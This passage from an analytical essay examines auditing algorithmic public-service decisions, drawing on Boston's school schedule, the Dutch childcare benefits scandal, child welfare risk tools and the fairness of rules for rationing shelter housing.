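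That seems too optimistic, because the civil rights groups objected to a burden that those aims didn't cover. But Ito is right that a numerical trade-off is easier to challenge and revise. Goodman points out that the team could have rerun the program with more weight on stability, though the schedule would have been somewhat less equitable. Before the vote, the district could have published several schedules and shown, for each, how many pupils would get the best slot and how many families' start times would change by more than an hour.

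The protest doesn't prove that the plan was worse than the old schedule. The teachers' union noted that its withdrawal was bad news for families who wanted later high school starts and for schools that finished after 4 p.m. Those families were less visible than the protesters. Boston also kept the algorithm's bus routing, which eliminated close to 50 routes and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year. This suggests that many people objected less to the use of an algorithm than to how the plan would change their day.

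### People missing from the records

A program can check only the cases in its database. Suppose that everyone with a correct claim at the invented benefits agency is entitled to the money, and that another 400 entitled households in group A and 1,200 in group B never apply. The benefit then reaches 95% of entitled households in group A but only 60% in group B. None of the agency's equity measures would show this gap, because they cover only the claims it received.

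The figures can even improve when people drop out. Suppose a longer form deters 300 claimants in group B, 100 of whom would have made errors. The group's error rate falls from 10% to 5.9%, close to group A's 5%. A manager might report that the gap had almost disappeared, although the benefit now reached only 53% of the entitled households in group B.

The Dutch government's efforts to repair the damage had a similar problem. In 2017 the National Ombudsman recommended compensation for families whose benefits the tax authority had wrongly stopped, but the government waited for parents to apply for damages. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims. Amnesty International notes that the true number was unknown.

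Witnesses had also told parliament that there were no signs of errors in other benefits. Two weeks before the 2020 report, the government announced it would extend compensation to people it had treated wrongly over healthcare, housing and child benefits. The earlier lack of recorded errors was therefore poor evidence that officials had made none.

Officials may also keep things out of the record. People who spoke to the Venice Commission described a government culture of not leaving a paper trail. The tax authority also appears to have withheld its general instructions from the case files it gave to the courts. A program that checked those files would have lacked the same evidence as the judges.

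Random reviews of unflagged claims would find some of the missing errors, and matching benefit records with tax records would help estimate how many entitled people never apply. But matching requires agencies to share personal data, and the 2024 inquiry found that the Dutch government had violated people's privacy through this kind of sharing. An agency could limit the risk by matching a random sample once, removing the names and using the result only to estimate the total. To reach the missing households, it would still need to advertise, simplify the form or work with local groups that people trust.

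### When a good exception looks like a violation

Child welfare agencies often have reason to depart from the usual procedure. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes a study with a Canadian agency that worried it was keeping some families in its care system for too long. The researchers tested whether language models could follow a family's progress from caseworkers' notes. The models showed potential for pointing out gaps in the work but missed developments in cases that required a social worker's judgement.

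One of the models was Llama 3.1, from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But no model can recognise a good reason that the caseworker never wrote down. If a case has been open for twice the average time, the agency may have neglected the family, or the family may be getting the long-term help it needs.

It can be a mistake to count every departure from a tool's recommendation as an error. Allegheny County wanted its tool, which scores families for the risk of child abuse or neglect, to make call screeners' decisions less subjective. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites a study by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues which found that decisions based on the tool alone would have been racially biased, and that screeners reduced the bias by overriding it. A program that checked whether screeners followed the score would have marked those overrides as violations.

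Officials can also use their freedom badly. Dutch officials who reviewed the parents selected by the risk model could label them fraudsters no matter how small the error. Claimants who know how to argue their case may get more exceptions than those who don't, and an official may be more sympathetic to people from a similar background.

Dutch lawmakers faced this choice in 2005. The Council of State's advisers warned against passing the benefits law without a hardship clause, but the Council for the Judiciary feared that such a clause would lead to frequent appeals. Parliament included a clause that covered only the effects of the assets test, and didn't extend it until 2020. The judiciary's worry was reasonable, since each appeal takes time and different judges may reach different results. But without a usable clause, the law still led to many appeals, and to far worse injustice.

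An agency can allow exceptions and still check them by comparing how often different groups benefit. Suppose officials extend the deadline for 48 of group A's 400 incomplete claims and 12 of group B's 200. The rates are 12% and 6%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifty. Someone should then read the files, including those of people who asked for more time and didn't get it.

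### Adapting to the measure

The Dutch tax authority had to show that its new methods of fighting fraud paid for themselves, and it did so by counting the money it recovered. Amnesty International argues that this encouraged officials to recover as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct. The 2024 inquiry also found that such "business cases" gave officials a reason to look for fraud where there was none.

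The strict repayment rule made the target much easier to reach. Suppose an anti-fraud team costs €900,000 a year. If each case brings in €9,000, as in the all-or-nothing example, the team covers its costs with 100 cases. If each brings in only €180, it needs 5,000. Officials under pressure to justify their budget would have had little reason to question the strict reading.

One anti-fraud team assumed that 80% of the people it investigated were "bad". While investigating a childminding agency, the tax authority unlawfully stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents, and eventually found no fraud. This could have looked like a success on a dashboard that counted stopped payments as savings.

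A better indicator would subtract money that the agency later had to return and count the objections it upheld. This would have weakened the Dutch incentive, but only slowly, because the highest court kept approving the repayments the agency demanded until 2019. People whose budget doesn't depend on the agency's results should also check those results.

Staff sometimes manipulate a system for good reasons. Moon and colleagues cite research in which caseworkers who knew a tool's weaknesses changed its inputs to avoid a wrong result. This may protect a family, but it makes the records inaccurate. If a caseworker lowers a risk factor to get a sensible score, the case passes the check because the input, score and decision all agree. An official way to override the score would let the caseworker make the same decision without falsifying the input.

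Suppliers have an incentive to adapt as well, as the Harvard exercise with the procurement checklist showed. If the benefits agency publishes 500 test claims, a supplier can adjust its model to do well on those claims without improving its results on others. The agency should keep some claims secret and replace them after each test. If a model gets 95% of the published claims right but only 82% of the secret ones, the lower figure is a better guide to how it will handle new claims.

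### Who decided to ration and automate?

A check on how an agency allocates a service usually treats the size of the budget as given. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) compare two simple rules to examine what happens when there isn't enough for everyone, even if the algorithm works exactly as intended.

Under a hierarchical rule, the agency serves one category completely before it moves to the next. If the budget runs out partway through a category, everyone in that category has the same chance:

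chance = places left ÷ people in the category

Under a weighted rule, each category gets a fixed share of the places:

chance = (category's share × places) ÷ people in the category

Suppose 300 people in families and 700 single adults need housing, and the city has 100 places. If families come first, each person in a family has a 33% chance and single adults have none. If families get 70% of the places and single adults 30%, the chances are 23% and 4%.

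Neither rule mentions refugees, but if refugees are more likely to be in families, both rules will favour them. Moon and Guha measure such side effects as both the difference between two groups' chances and the ratio of those chances. They take the logarithm of the ratio so that a twofold advantage counts the same in either direction. If two groups' chances are 40% and 1%, the difference is 39 percentage points and the ratio is 40. If both chances rise by one point, the difference stays the same but the ratio falls to 20.5. A small change in the budget can therefore have a large effect on the ratio when one group's chance is close to zero.

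The rules were applied to shelter data from a large North American city in October 2024. With enough housing for 5% of the shelter population, or 468 people, putting families first gives refugees a 5.5% chance of getting housing and others a 4.4% chance. The difference is 1.1 percentage points, but it makes refugees about 26% more likely to get housing. With weights of 0.7 for families and 0.3 for single adults, this relative advantage falls to 13%.

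The choice of measure could therefore determine whether a rule passes. Putting families first would pass a limit of two percentage points but narrowly fail the four-fifths rule that American regulators use for hiring, because the other residents' rate is about 79% of the refugees'. The weighted rule would pass both.

The example shows a weaker effect than the general argument describes. When housing is so scarce that only families get any, cutting the budget further doesn't change the ratio. The ratio becomes extreme only if very few members of one group are in the categories that get housing. Moon and Guha also chose the weights arbitrarily and modelled a single round of allocation. They argue that people who need housing may feel the relative gap more than the absolute one, but they didn't ask shelter residents whether this is true.

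Moon and Guha warn against treating efficient prioritisation as a reason to cut resources, because differences between groups can become starkest when resources are scarcest. This broader point doesn't depend on the 26% figure. Under either rule, about 8,900 of the roughly 9,400 people in the shelters get no housing. A city could pass every test of how it shares out homes and never have to explain why it has so few.

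An official with 468 homes to allocate has to choose who gets them. A lottery would give everyone the same chance, but it would ignore that some people need help much more urgently. Moon and Guha accept this and don't reject prioritisation. An agency could at least publish the number of people it turned away beside the result of its equity check, so that those who set the budget can't present a fair division as an adequate service.

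Saxena and Guha describe a 2023 audit of the Allegheny tool in which Gerchick and colleagues argued that the developers' design decisions were in effect policy choices made without democratic oversight. For example, the tool combined risk scores for everyone in a household, so a family could count as risky because of one member. A program could confirm that the tool had calculated the household's score correctly, but not that the county should judge people by whom they live with. The county may have changed the tool since the audit.

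Some governments have stopped using such tools. Los Angeles County and Illinois shut down their predictive child welfare programmes, and Oregon did the same in June 2022. In the Netherlands, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling in May 2026 because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*. Amsterdam's test of its own caseworkers showed that stopping doesn't remove bias, so an agency should compare the tool with the best manual process it could afford.

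### What better data or drafting could fix

Better data would help most with people missing from the data and with gaming. Random reviews, surveys of people who never applied and secret test cases would make a pass more informative. The Venice Commission also suggests keeping anonymised training data so that auditors can look for bias years later. These measures would still miss some people who avoid the government, and staff and suppliers would find new ways to game their targets, but an agency could keep reducing both problems.

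Better drafting could have prevented some of the harm in the Netherlands. A ban on nationality as a risk factor is easy to check, and so is a rule that every accusation of gross negligence must include a reason. A usable hardship clause would have let officials make exceptions lawfully. The Venice Commission also recommends setting a date for reviewing new kinds of laws, which would give officials a reason to look for problems before a scandal exposes them.

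Even with complete records and perfect wording, people would still disagree about how much a parent should repay after an honest mistake, and whether a fairer school timetable is worth the disruption to families. A city would still have to decide how much to spend on housing. Data can only clarify the consequences of these choices. Even a careful official will sometimes meet a case that justifies an exception nobody thought to write down.
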